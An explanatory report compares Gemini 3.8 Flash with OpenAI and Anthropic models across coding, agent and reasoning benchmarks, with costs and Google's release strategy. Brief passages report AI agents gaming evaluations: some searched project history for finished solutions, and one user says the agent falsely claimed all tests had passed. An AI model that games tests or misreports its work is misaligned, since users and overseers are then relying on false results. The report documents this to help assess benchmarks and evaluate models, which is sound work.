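*Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reported that Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI responded with new models. In April 2026, as Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a town hall that Google DeepMind had to move faster.

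Much of the extra effort went into coding. Google had devoted more researchers' time and computing power to Gemini's coding abilities since the beginning of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Shao summarises. The Information reported that by April Google had also formed a coding "strike team", with Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu directly involved. Android Authority, citing The Information, reported that the team's leader was Sebastian Borgeaud, who had led pre-training at Google DeepMind. In a memo, Brin urged staff to close Google's gap in "agent execution" and to turn its models into "primary developers" of code.

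The team concentrated on long, complex tasks, such as understanding a large existing codebase or writing a complete program, according to heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*. heise also describes internal models that handle Google's own code better than its public models do. Google cannot release the internal models because they contain trade secrets, but it could use them to build better public ones.

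These accounts rely heavily on unnamed insiders, but public test scores also showed a large gap. In mid-June, Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 70%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 67%, Gemini 3.5 Flash at 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google's flagship line, at 12%.

### How DeepSWE works

Datacurve, which makes training data for AI models, built DeepSWE to measure how well agents handle substantial programming jobs. The test has 113 tasks in five programming languages across 91 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results.

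Many older tests reuse changes that programmers have already made to public projects, so a model may have seen the answers in training. In *DeepSWE*, a conference talk on behalf of Datacurve, Shi (2026) said that the company instead commissions new tasks, often from the projects' maintainers.

Each task starts with a request that is usually less than a page long. The agent has to explore the project and work out what to change. Datacurve's reference solutions are much longer than the requests, averaging 668 lines of code, and agents edit seven files on average.

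One of Shi's examples involves hooks, pieces of code that a program runs at a set moment, such as just before it saves a file. Some hooks finish at once, while others have to wait, perhaps for a download. An agent asked to support both kinds must find the code that runs the hooks, make it wait when necessary and keep the rest of the program working.

The agent works in an isolated environment without internet access and saves its changes when it finishes. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, software then copies only those changes into a fresh environment and runs tests that the agent has never seen. The tests check what the program does, not how the code is organised. Each attempt either passes or fails, so an agent that handles the quick hooks but not the slow ones fails the task.

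The fresh environment stops an agent from passing by tampering with the tests. Version 1.1 also deletes any project history after the task's starting point, because some agents search it for a finished solution. In the runs Shi's team examined, including some on an older test, SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 looked for one 25% of the time, compared with about 1% for the Gemini models.

Each model attempts every task four times at a given effort level, for 452 attempts in total. The score is pass@1, the share of scored attempts that pass. An agent that runs out of time or fills its context window fails the attempt, but Datacurve excludes attempts that broke down because of a provider fault.

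All the models on Datacurve's public leaderboard use the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. This makes comparisons fairer, but a programmer who uses 3.8 Flash in Antigravity may get different results. Shi said that models performed about as well in mini-SWE-agent as in their own companies' harnesses, but that check covered only ten SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Shi also acknowledged that DeepSWE has too few tasks that involve finding bugs or reorganising existing code, which take up much of a programmer's time.

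### The scores in Google's launch table

Google published its launch scores as an image. Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026) transcribes them, and Zeeb's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (2026) lists the same numbers. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 are cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
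|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | 89.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.3% | 85.8% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 89.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.6% | 87.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.8% | 80.4% | 12.4% |

The DeepSWE scores of 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 differ by one or two attempts out of 452. Shao notes that their error ranges overlap, so neither model was measurably better. 3.8 Flash's 8-point gain over 3.7 Flash is much less likely to be due to chance.

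Google seems to have changed its DeepSWE figure soon after publishing it. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash rolling out three weeks after last release* (2026) includes the note "Updated DeepSWE v1.1 score" but gives neither the old number nor a reason. On launch day, a commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, saw 3.8 Flash at the top of Datacurve's leaderboard, ahead of Opus 5. The first figure may therefore have been slightly higher, or the order may have been an effect of rounding, since both scores round to 74%. The present figure looks sound, because Datacurve's own result for 3.8 Flash was 73.8% on 22 September, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* (2026).

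Google did most of its catching up on this test before 3.8 Flash. Its best Flash score rose 28 points between the June leaderboard and the release of 3.7 Flash in August, then another 8 with 3.8 Flash in September. Part of the first rise may reflect a higher effort level, because Datacurve's June score for 3.5 Flash was at medium effort.

The newer models may have improved partly because they check their work more. DeepSWE's instructions don't mention writing tests, so Datacurve can see which agents write them unprompted. Shi reported that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in most runs, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much less often. Google describes 3.8 Flash as more diligent than its predecessor, which would fit this explanation, but nobody has published how often it writes tests.

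Google may also have trained 3.8 Flash on tasks that resemble DeepSWE's. DeepSWE's tasks and reference solutions are public, so a company could train on them directly. There is no evidence that Google did, but the possibility makes DeepSWE a less reliable test of each new generation of models.

### What a DeepSWE task costs

Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort cost an average of $2.36 per attempt on DeepSWE, compared with $11.84 for Opus 5 at maximum effort. Shao reports that 3.8 Flash wrote more tokens and took more steps than Opus 5, and was cheaper only because its price per token was much lower.

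Customers also pay for failed attempts. Dividing the average cost by the share of attempts that passed gives about $3.20 per solved task for 3.8 Flash and $16.00 for Opus 5.

If Datacurve used Google's introductory prices, the cost of an attempt will rise to about $4.72 in January. That is still two-fifths of the Opus 5 figure, and less than the $7.34 per attempt that Gemini 3.5 Flash cost in June, when it solved half as many tasks.

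The comparison favors Google a little because it uses Opus 5 at its most expensive effort level. At a lower level, Opus 5 would probably cost less and solve somewhat fewer tasks. OpenAI's models may also be closer competitors on price. In June, GPT-5.5 scored 67% at $7.23 per attempt, while Claude Fable 5 scored only 3 points higher and cost about three times as much.

### One test, two scores

Terminal-Bench tests agents at a command line, where the user types instructions instead of clicking icons. A task might be to repair a broken web server. When the agent finishes, a program checks whether the server works.

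According to *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for this kind of work, version 2.1 has 89 tasks and replaced version 2.0, whose faults made results hard to reproduce and scores too low. In Google's table, 3.8 Flash has the highest score, but it leads Opus 5 by 0.3 points, about a quarter of one task.

Another published score for 3.8 Flash on the same version differs by far more than that. IntuitionLabs cites 81.3% from the independent testing firm Vals AI, but it took the figure from BenchLM, a site that collects scores from elsewhere.

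The 8-point gap could come from differences in the set-up, such as the harness. In an archived benchmark from Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent but 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. It also cost nearly three times as much per test in mini-SWE-agent.

Harnesses can also limit how long an agent works. *T1* capped each task at 60 rounds of commands and one hour. A limit like that could hurt 3.8 Flash, which takes many steps. On DeepSWE in June, every model on Datacurve's leaderboard averaged at least 70 steps, so a 60-step limit would have cut off many runs.

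The effort level also affects the score. On CursorBench 3.2, a test of coding across several files, 3.8 Flash scored 69.2% at high effort and 67.0% at medium, according to Tabbit. Medium is the default, so a tester who didn't change the setting would get the lower score.

Google's table does not list the harness or effort level for each row. In its May evaluation notes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google (2026) said that it ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 on its own models and took its rivals' scores from the public leaderboard, all with the Terminus 2 harness. If it did the same in September, the scores share a harness but come from different testers.

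Even small changes in the test procedure can affect a score. When Datacurve revised DeepSWE in June, it kept the same tasks but changed how it ran and graded them, and removed some unreliable tests. GPT-5.5's top score fell by 3 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 28% to 37%, the largest change among the ten setups that Datacurve tested both ways.

The gain over 3.7 Flash is better supported than the lead over Opus 5. Artificial Analysis also ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 and lists it among the tests on which 3.8 Flash improved. The 0.3-point lead over Opus 5 is too small to mean anything, because a different setup can change the score by several points.

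### The gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 4.0 came out in late August, days before Google released 3.8 Flash. Every model in Google's table scored much lower on it than on version 2.1, but 3.8 Flash fell by 70 points, compared with 37 for Opus 5.

Some users took this as a sign that Google had tuned its model to older tests. *谷歌邪修Gemini 3.8 Flash！险胜DeepSeek，姚顺宇：RSI一大步* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, repeats the charge, citing the weak result on version 4.0. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company has little time to prepare for a test that is a few days old.

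However, the other scores suggest a different explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 fell by 68 points and GPT-5.6 Terra by 64, about as much as 3.8 Flash did. The expensive models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell least. It looks as if version 2.1 had become too easy to separate strong models from cheaper ones, and version 4.0 separates them again. Gemini 3.8 Flash also beat 3.7 Flash by 8 points on the new test, which would be surprising if Google had only improved its results on older tests.

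Differences in task length could explain why models that look equal on one test are far apart on another. Suppose one model gets 99.9% of its steps right and another gets 99.5%, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Over 50 steps, the first model succeeds 95% of the time and the second 78%. Over 250 steps, they succeed 78% and 29% of the time. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is weaker in practice, but small differences in reliability still matter more on longer tasks.

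*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a separate test with 46 long tasks, gives some support for this. Its 17 agents averaged 239 rounds and nearly 89 minutes per task, with a 90-minute limit. They often failed even though many individual steps were right, because they could not keep making progress, check that they had finished or stay within the time limit.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 may also measure more than coding. In its table, Google describes version 2.1 as "agentic terminal coding" and version 4.0 as "general agent capabilities". Some of the 33-point gap between 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 may come from other kinds of work. The gap is strong evidence that Opus 5 was the better agent for hard command-line jobs, but weaker evidence that it was better at programming.

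### Results from programmers and users

The maintainers of Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, run a coding test with 21 tasks. On the day Google released 3.8 Flash, Ruby on Rails (2026) published scores of 92% for Opus 5 and 71% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. That 21-point gap is more than twice as large as the one between the same two models on DeepSWE. The test is small, with three runs per task, and the results did not yet include 3.8 Flash. But they suggest that a model can do well on DeepSWE and still be much weaker in a particular programming environment.

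Gemini 3.8 Flash also did less well in Code Arena's web development ranking, which is based on people's votes. It ranked 18th on 3 September, according to Tabbit. Voters may consider how a page looks as well as whether it works, so this ranking and DeepSWE measure somewhat different things.

One user reported a more serious problem in a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3.5 -3.8 flash review on real ML and DS jobs*. The user writes that Antigravity, running 3.8 Flash, said all the relevant tests had passed when it had run only some of them. A second review, using the full set, found that the new code had broken existing features. This is one person's experience, and the harness may have partly caused the error, but it shows why programmers have reason to rerun the tests instead of relying on the agent's report.

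### When the cheaper model is good enough

The DeepSWE results give a company good reason to try 3.8 Flash first when it needs a well-defined change to an existing program and has good tests to check the result. The company can then send the tasks that 3.8 Flash fails to a stronger model. If 3.8 Flash solves 74% of the tasks and Opus 5 handles the rest, the average cost is about $5.47 per task at September prices, less than half the cost of using Opus 5 for everything.

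The savings could also pay for repeated attempts on harder work. Nobody has published what Terminal-Bench 4.0 costs to run with each model. But if five runs of 3.8 Flash cost as much as one run of Opus 5, and each Flash run had an independent 19.1% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed 65% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the single Opus 5 run.

In practice, the result would probably be much worse. A model that fails a task because it lacks the skill will usually fail again. The company also needs a reliable way to pick out the successful run. Good automatic tests make this easy, but for a loosely described job someone may have to read all five results, and their time could easily cost more than the tokens.

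### Where coding scores stand now

Google and its rivals have released stronger models since September. The table lists some of the DeepSWE v1.1 scores that LLM Reference collected, with the date it recorded each one.

| Model | Score | Who ran the test | Recorded (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta | 12 October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind | 17 October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5% | Moonshot | 23 October |
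| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic | 9 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve | 22 September |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | Datacurve | 22 September |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 73.7% | MiniMax | 19 October |

Only the scores for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 Flash come from Datacurve's own leaderboard. Google DeepMind used the same harness for Gemini 4 Argon, so its score, 4 points higher than 3.8 Flash's, is fairly comparable. Moonshot ran Kimi K3.1 Pro in Claude Code, and Anthropic did not name the harness it used for Fable 5.2.

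All seven scores are within about 5 points of each other, whereas the models on Datacurve's June leaderboard ranged from 12% to 70%. Shi had criticised SWE-Bench Pro because the best models' scores were too close to distinguish the models, and DeepSWE now has much the same problem. A high DeepSWE score is therefore less impressive than it was in September, and a harder test such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a better guide to whether Google has caught up.

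## How did Gemini 3.8 Flash compare overall with Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra?

At launch, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2 points below GPT-5.6 Sol and 7 below Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index, but cost much less per task. It beat some flagship models on tests of finance, law and biology but was well behind them on general office work and computer use. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a day later. Astra's lead was only 2 points on that week's index, but as much as 65 points on a test with unfamiliar games.

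### The Intelligence Index at launch

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released the day before 3.8 Flash, led the index with 66 points at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61, also at maximum effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 at high effort, its top setting.

When a safety check flagged a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which together generated about 4% of the tokens in the test.

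Gemini 3.8 Flash at full effort scored about the same as Fable 5.1 at its lowest effort level, which scored 58. Flash was also sometimes slower, taking 2.5 minutes per task at high effort in Artificial Analysis's measurements, compared with 2.1 minutes for Fable 5.1 at medium effort. Flash's clear advantage was cost, since Fable 5.1 at maximum effort cost more than six times as much per task.

By 3 September, at least seven models from other companies had higher index scores than Gemini 3.8, which Google called its best reasoning and coding model yet. These were Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Grok 4.6 from xAI, and Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta. Willison (2026) quotes Astra's first score as 61, the same as Sol's and lower than Muse Spark 1.3's.

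Most of the 3-point gain over 3.7 Flash came from tests of agents, including 𝜏³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GDPval-AA v2. In the company Sierra's 𝜏³-Banking, an agent has to use the right tools to handle a bank's customer requests. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 45%, 12 points more than 3.7 Flash. Google Cloud lists a smaller rise, from 30.9% to 38.1%, perhaps because it used a different version or set-up.

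The gain on 𝜏³-Banking probably added little to the total. The test counted for 5% of the index in the 4 September version, so a 12-point gain would add only 0.6 points. If the weight was similar at launch, most of the improvement came from the other tests.

### Why the same model now scores 31

Artificial Analysis began rebuilding the index two days after Google released 3.8 Flash. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) added tests of long office projects and long documents, and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy for the best models. In version 4.3, in use by 9 September, it replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0 and 𝜏³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows. Within about a week, these changes had removed two of the tests that had helped 3.8 Flash most.

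The first update alone changed Google's position, although Google had not changed 3.8 Flash or its price. On 2 September, the model was on the index's cost frontier, meaning no other model was both cheaper per task and at least as good. On 4 September, only models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai were on the frontier, and Google ranked seventh among AI developers.

The table gives each model's score at its highest effort level.

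| Index version | In use (2026) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | Early September | 59 | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.3 | By 9 September | – | 47 | 53 | 53 |
| 5 | December | 31 | – | 50 | 57 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash now scores 31 at high effort, 30 at medium and 22 at low, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash vs Qwen3.5 4B*. The current figures for Fable 5.1 and Astra are from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* and *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The order within each row is informative, but points from different rows are not comparable. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 89% of Fable 5.1's score at launch and has 62% of it now. Astra started level with Sol and was 6 points ahead of it by 9 September.

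The newer tests involve much longer tasks. In AA-Briefcase, an agent gets thousands of files from a simulated business project lasting several weeks and can take up to 500 turns on each task. Tests of agents make up 60% of the current index, according to Artificial Analysis's published weights. That weighting favors models that can stay on task for hours, which was already 3.8 Flash's weak point on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

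To make the index harder to game, Artificial Analysis also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% in version 4.2, because developers can't train a model on material they have never seen. This change alone would lower the score of a model tuned to public tests relative to other models. But 3.8 Flash also did badly on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public, so the length and difficulty of the tasks probably matter more.

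At medium effort, 3.8 Flash now scores below 38, the median for the models Artificial Analysis calls comparable. The comparison is harsh because Artificial Analysis's top price group includes every model above about $1 per million tokens, from 3.8 Flash to GPT-6 Astra, and many of those models are newer.

The harder tasks have hurt its cost advantage too. At high effort, 3.8 Flash costs $7.77 per task on the current index, more than the $6.24 for Astra at maximum effort. Much of this is probably because the tasks are longer.

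### Google's own table outside coding

Google's launch table compares 3.8 Flash with two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and with the Sol and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Zeeb transcribes 14 rows of results, and 3.8 Flash has the highest score in eight. SiliconANGLE counted nine wins in 16 tests. The ninth win may come from a long-video test for which Google gave 3.8 Flash two scores, but that still leaves one of SiliconANGLE's 16 tests unexplained.

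The next table covers the 11 results outside coding and command-line work. A win means 3.8 Flash scored higher than all four rivals. Scores are percentages, except the GDPval-AA v2 scores, which are ratings.

| Test | What it covers | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Finance Agent v2 | Financial analysis | 61.4 | 58.6 | 53.8 | Win |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 10.0 | 6.7 | 2.5 | Win |
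| GDPval-AA v2 | Work from many professions | 1545 | 1824 | 1710 | Loss |
| OSWorld-2.0 | Operating a computer | 59.0 | 75.4 | 62.6 | Loss |
| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | 35.0 | 37.0 | 40.0 | Loss |
| HLE-Verified | Expert questions | 54.9 | 54.4 | 54.5 | Win |
| CharXiv | Charts, without tools | 86.2 | 83.7 | 85.8 | Win |
| LVBench | Long videos | 87.8 | 75.4 | 82.1 | Win |
| BioMysteryBench, hard for humans | Bioinformatics | 56.5 | 49.4 | 44.7 | Win |
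| BioMysteryBench, solvable by humans | Bioinformatics | 88.8 | 90.1 | – | Loss |
| LABBench2 | Biology research tasks | 86.2 | 84.2 | – | Win |

Google published these numbers itself, and they are not independent tests, as Tabbit points out.

Two of the seven wins are practically ties. Gemini 3.8 Flash led Sol by 0.4 points on HLE-Verified, a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, and led Terra by 0.3 points on CharXiv. Its lead over Opus 5 on the harder half of BioMysteryBench is larger but may amount to only six answers. The published percentages all match fractions of 85, which would mean 3.8 Flash got 48 answers right and Opus 5 got 42.

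On three of the tests that Gemini 3.8 Flash won, Google was already ahead before the September release. Gemini 3.7 Flash had outscored the four rivals on the finance, law and video tests. Its finance score was 59.0%, compared with 61.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

#### How the scoring affects the results in law and documents

The benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, tests work such as drafting legal documents. Google reported the all-pass rate, which counts a task as passed only if the model meets every requirement. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 10% of the tasks, and 3.7 Flash passed 8.8%.

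In August, Google DeepMind reported a score of 90.7% for 3.7 Flash on Harvey LAB-AA, a version of the same benchmark. That figure was probably the share of individual requirements met. A contract review that meets nine of its ten requirements would score 90% by that method and zero under all-pass. The stricter method also separates the models more clearly. Claude Sonnet 5 was less than a point behind 3.7 Flash in August, but in September it scored 5.0% and 3.7 Flash scored 8.8%.

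Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best model in Google's table at legal work, but about nine in ten of its attempts had at least one fault. A lawyer could use it for first drafts if someone checked them closely.

GDP.pdf, by the company Surge AI, also uses an all-pass score. It has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of documents, with about 13 criteria per task. 3.8 Flash passed roughly a third of the tasks. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time would get about the same score if its mistakes were independent.

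Scores on GDP.pdf vary widely between testers. Google reported 40.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis measured 28.2% in early September. Artificial Analysis also measured 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra, the highest score in its test, so the 35.0% that Google reported for 3.8 Flash doesn't show that it reads documents better than Astra.

#### The two clearest losses

GDPval-AA covers economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. An agent produces files such as reports or spreadsheets, and judges compare them with another model's work on the same task. Artificial Analysis turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Opus 5 was 279 points ahead of 3.8 Flash, which under the usual Elo formula means judges would prefer Opus 5's work about 83% of the time. Sol's 165-point lead over 3.8 Flash corresponds to about 72%.

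OSWorld-2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.0%, which was 8 points more than 3.7 Flash and one of the largest improvements in the table, but still 16 points behind Opus 5. The scores include partial credit, so 3.8 Flash did not necessarily finish 59% of the tasks.

The finance and legal tests also use agents, so 3.8 Flash can't simply be bad at agentic work. GDPval-AA and OSWorld cover a much wider range of jobs, so the results would fit a model that Google had trained heavily in a few professional fields. Google has not said which fields it concentrated on.

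### Which rivals Google left out

Google's table left out both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. Google may not have had time to test Fable 5.1, which was only a day old, but that doesn't explain the omission of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Google did include Fable 5 in a separate chart about resistance to malicious instructions.

Gemini 3.8 Flash would probably have had at least one fewer win if the comparison had included the Fable models. On the original Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Fable 5.1 and 55.5% for Fable 5, its two highest scores to that point. 3.8 Flash led by 0.4 points on the corrected version and might well have lost that lead to them. On GDPval-AA, however, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 scored too closely to separate, so Opus 5 was a reasonable substitute for Fable 5.1.

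In August, Google compared 3.7 Flash with Sonnet 5, Terra and Muse Spark 1.2, all cheaper than the flagships. For 3.8 Flash it chose a stronger set of models, replacing Muse Spark with Opus 5 and Sol. It also removed from its table the Intelligence Index, on which 3.8 Flash would have ranked behind both Opus 5 and Sol.

### GPT-6 Astra, a day later

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a limited set of organisations got it that day, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow "in the coming days". ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, dates GPT-6 to 2 September in its results, but Axios, Artificial Analysis and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) all give 3 September.

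Google and OpenAI were aiming at much of the same work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* emphasises software engineering, computer use, science and professional tasks, and Google made similar claims for coding, agents and specialised fields. Both companies restricted their models' strongest security abilities to trusted users.

Neither company has disclosed the size of its model. The prices suggest very different products, though prices also reflect discounts and profit margins. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic charges for Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). Both rates are more than 13 times Google's introductory prices.

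OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, but its first independent score, on the index as it stood that day, was 5 points behind Fable 5.1 and only 2 ahead of 3.8 Flash. By 9 September, after both updates to the index, Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied for first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra's cost per task was about 40% of Fable 5.1's.

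Results on individual tests were also mixed. On the coding test DeepSWE, Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Astra, almost 6 points below the score Google reported for 3.8 Flash, although the two models scored nearly the same in Datacurve's own runs. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra's score was about three times the one Google reported for 3.8 Flash. On GDPval-AA, Astra scored about 45 rating points below Sol. It took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, so it may have stopped too early.

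### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 differ most on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 35.0% and 99.95%, respectively.

The two older ARC tests use puzzles made of coloured grids. A model sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses games. Buntz (2026) explains in the magazine *Research & Development World* that, without instructions, an agent has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan efficient moves.

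For example, an agent might press a key and see a red block move. After a few more moves it might find that the block opens a door when it touches a blue square. Someone who has played other games would soon guess that the door is the way out. The agent has to work this out by experimenting, and ARC Prize compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people need.

| Model | Listed release date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
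|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 family, including Sol | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 97.5% | 90.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-6 family, including Astra | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |

These models now score about the same on the first test and differ by only 6 points on the second. So most of the difference between Astra and 3.8 Flash appears only when the model has to learn by acting.

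Some of the gap may come from the harness. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model using the Standard harness carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

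In the red block example, an agent on the Standard harness that didn't note what opened the door might have to work it out again. The adapter keeps that reasoning, which can save moves and money. The full test cost $26,000 with the Standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter.

ARC Prize does not state on its results page which harness it used for 3.8 Flash. If it used the Standard harness, the fair comparison is between 3.8 Flash's 35.0% and Astra's 62.7%, a gap of about 28 points. If 3.8 Flash also had an adapter, the fair comparison is with Astra's 99.95%, a gap of about 65 points. Astra was clearly better either way, but the 65-point gap may greatly exaggerate the difference between the models themselves.

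The same caution applies to Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports much better results for Sol when the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI claimed that Sol then beat Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general settings available to every API customer were fair, but harnesses built specifically for the benchmark were not.

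### What "approaching frontier models" meant that week

Google claimed that Gemini 3.8 Flash was "often approaching the performance of higher-cost frontier models". This was fair on 2 September, judged against the flagships in Google's own table. 3.8 Flash had the best score, or was within 1.5 points of it, in ten of the 14 rows. Even its 35.0% on ARC-AGI-3 was higher than the 30.2% that ARC Prize listed for Opus 5.

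The word "often" in Google's claim is important, though, because 3.8 Flash wasn't close to Opus 5 on GDPval-AA, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench 4.0, the tests most like giving a model a varied job and letting it work on its own. Fable 5.1 had also advanced the frontier a day before Google made the claim.

Astra's release weakened the claim most for unfamiliar problems, where 3.8 Flash had been slightly ahead of Opus 5 but was now far behind the best model. It mattered much less to companies that wanted financial analysis or routine coding at a low price, especially as most developers couldn't use Astra yet. Google caught up on ARC-AGI-3 with Gemini 4 Argon, which was released on 13 October and scored 97.5%.

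## Why did Google release four Flash models before a new flagship?

Google planned to release a new flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June 2026, but apparently could not improve it enough over Flash to justify a launch. Flash models were cheaper to improve and in heavy demand, so Google kept releasing them until Gemini 4 was ready in the autumn.

### The flagship that never arrived

When Google released 3.5 Flash on 19 May, its staff were already using 3.5 Pro. Google wrote that it looked forward to "rolling it out next month", but it did not release the model in June.

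In July, Bloomberg reported that 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, partly because of problems with coding. Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues* says ten current and former employees described frustration inside the company. Google had updated the training data in late June to fix the coding problems, but the results were disappointing, according to 杨's *谷歌大跌5%！报道：Gemini旗舰模型发布延期，编程能力提升不及预期*. Google's share price fell almost 5% on the news. The company replied that it was testing 3.5 Pro and an upgraded Flash with partners.

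Google released 3.6 Flash and teased Gemini 4 on 21 July, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026). Lundy reported in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* that Gemini 4 was then in pre-training. Google was therefore training the next generation before it had finished releasing the current one.

When 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August, Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) pointed out that the Pro model was still missing. On 3 September, the day after 3.8 Flash launched, Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon".

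By then the Wall Street Journal had reported that Google dropped internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they improved too little on Flash. Two summaries of that report differ slightly. Shao writes that Google discarded candidates, which would leave room for another attempt. Android Authority's *Gemini 3.8 Flash could land any day now* (2026) says that Google had scrapped 3.5 Pro and might go straight to a Pro model in the Gemini 4 series.

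Each new Flash model also made the Pro model harder to justify. A Pro model costs more to run, so it has to be clearly better for customers to choose it. On the coding test DeepSWE, Google's best Flash score rose from 37% in June to 65% in August. A Pro candidate that scored 60% would have been well ahead of Flash in June but behind it by mid-August.

### Why Flash was easier to improve

The Journal's sources pointed out that Flash's lower computing needs let several teams experiment in parallel. Suppose a training experiment on Pro uses as much computing as five on Flash, and each experiment has a 25% chance of producing a useful improvement. Running five Flash experiments instead of one Pro experiment would raise the chance of at least one improvement from 25% to 76%. These numbers are invented, and real experiments are not independent, but the example shows how a modest difference in computing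 needs can make one line of models improve much faster. The agent loops that Google described in September may have sped up the work further.

This helps explain why Google released Flash models so quickly. It doesn't explain the failure of 3.5 Pro, because Google knew what large models cost to train when it promised one for June.

### Growing demand and scarce computing power

Google also had commercial reasons to concentrate on Flash. Shao reports that, on its July earnings call, Google said its model APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, up 38% from 16 billion in the previous quarter. Google said its computing power remained constrained, which favors models that need less of it per token.

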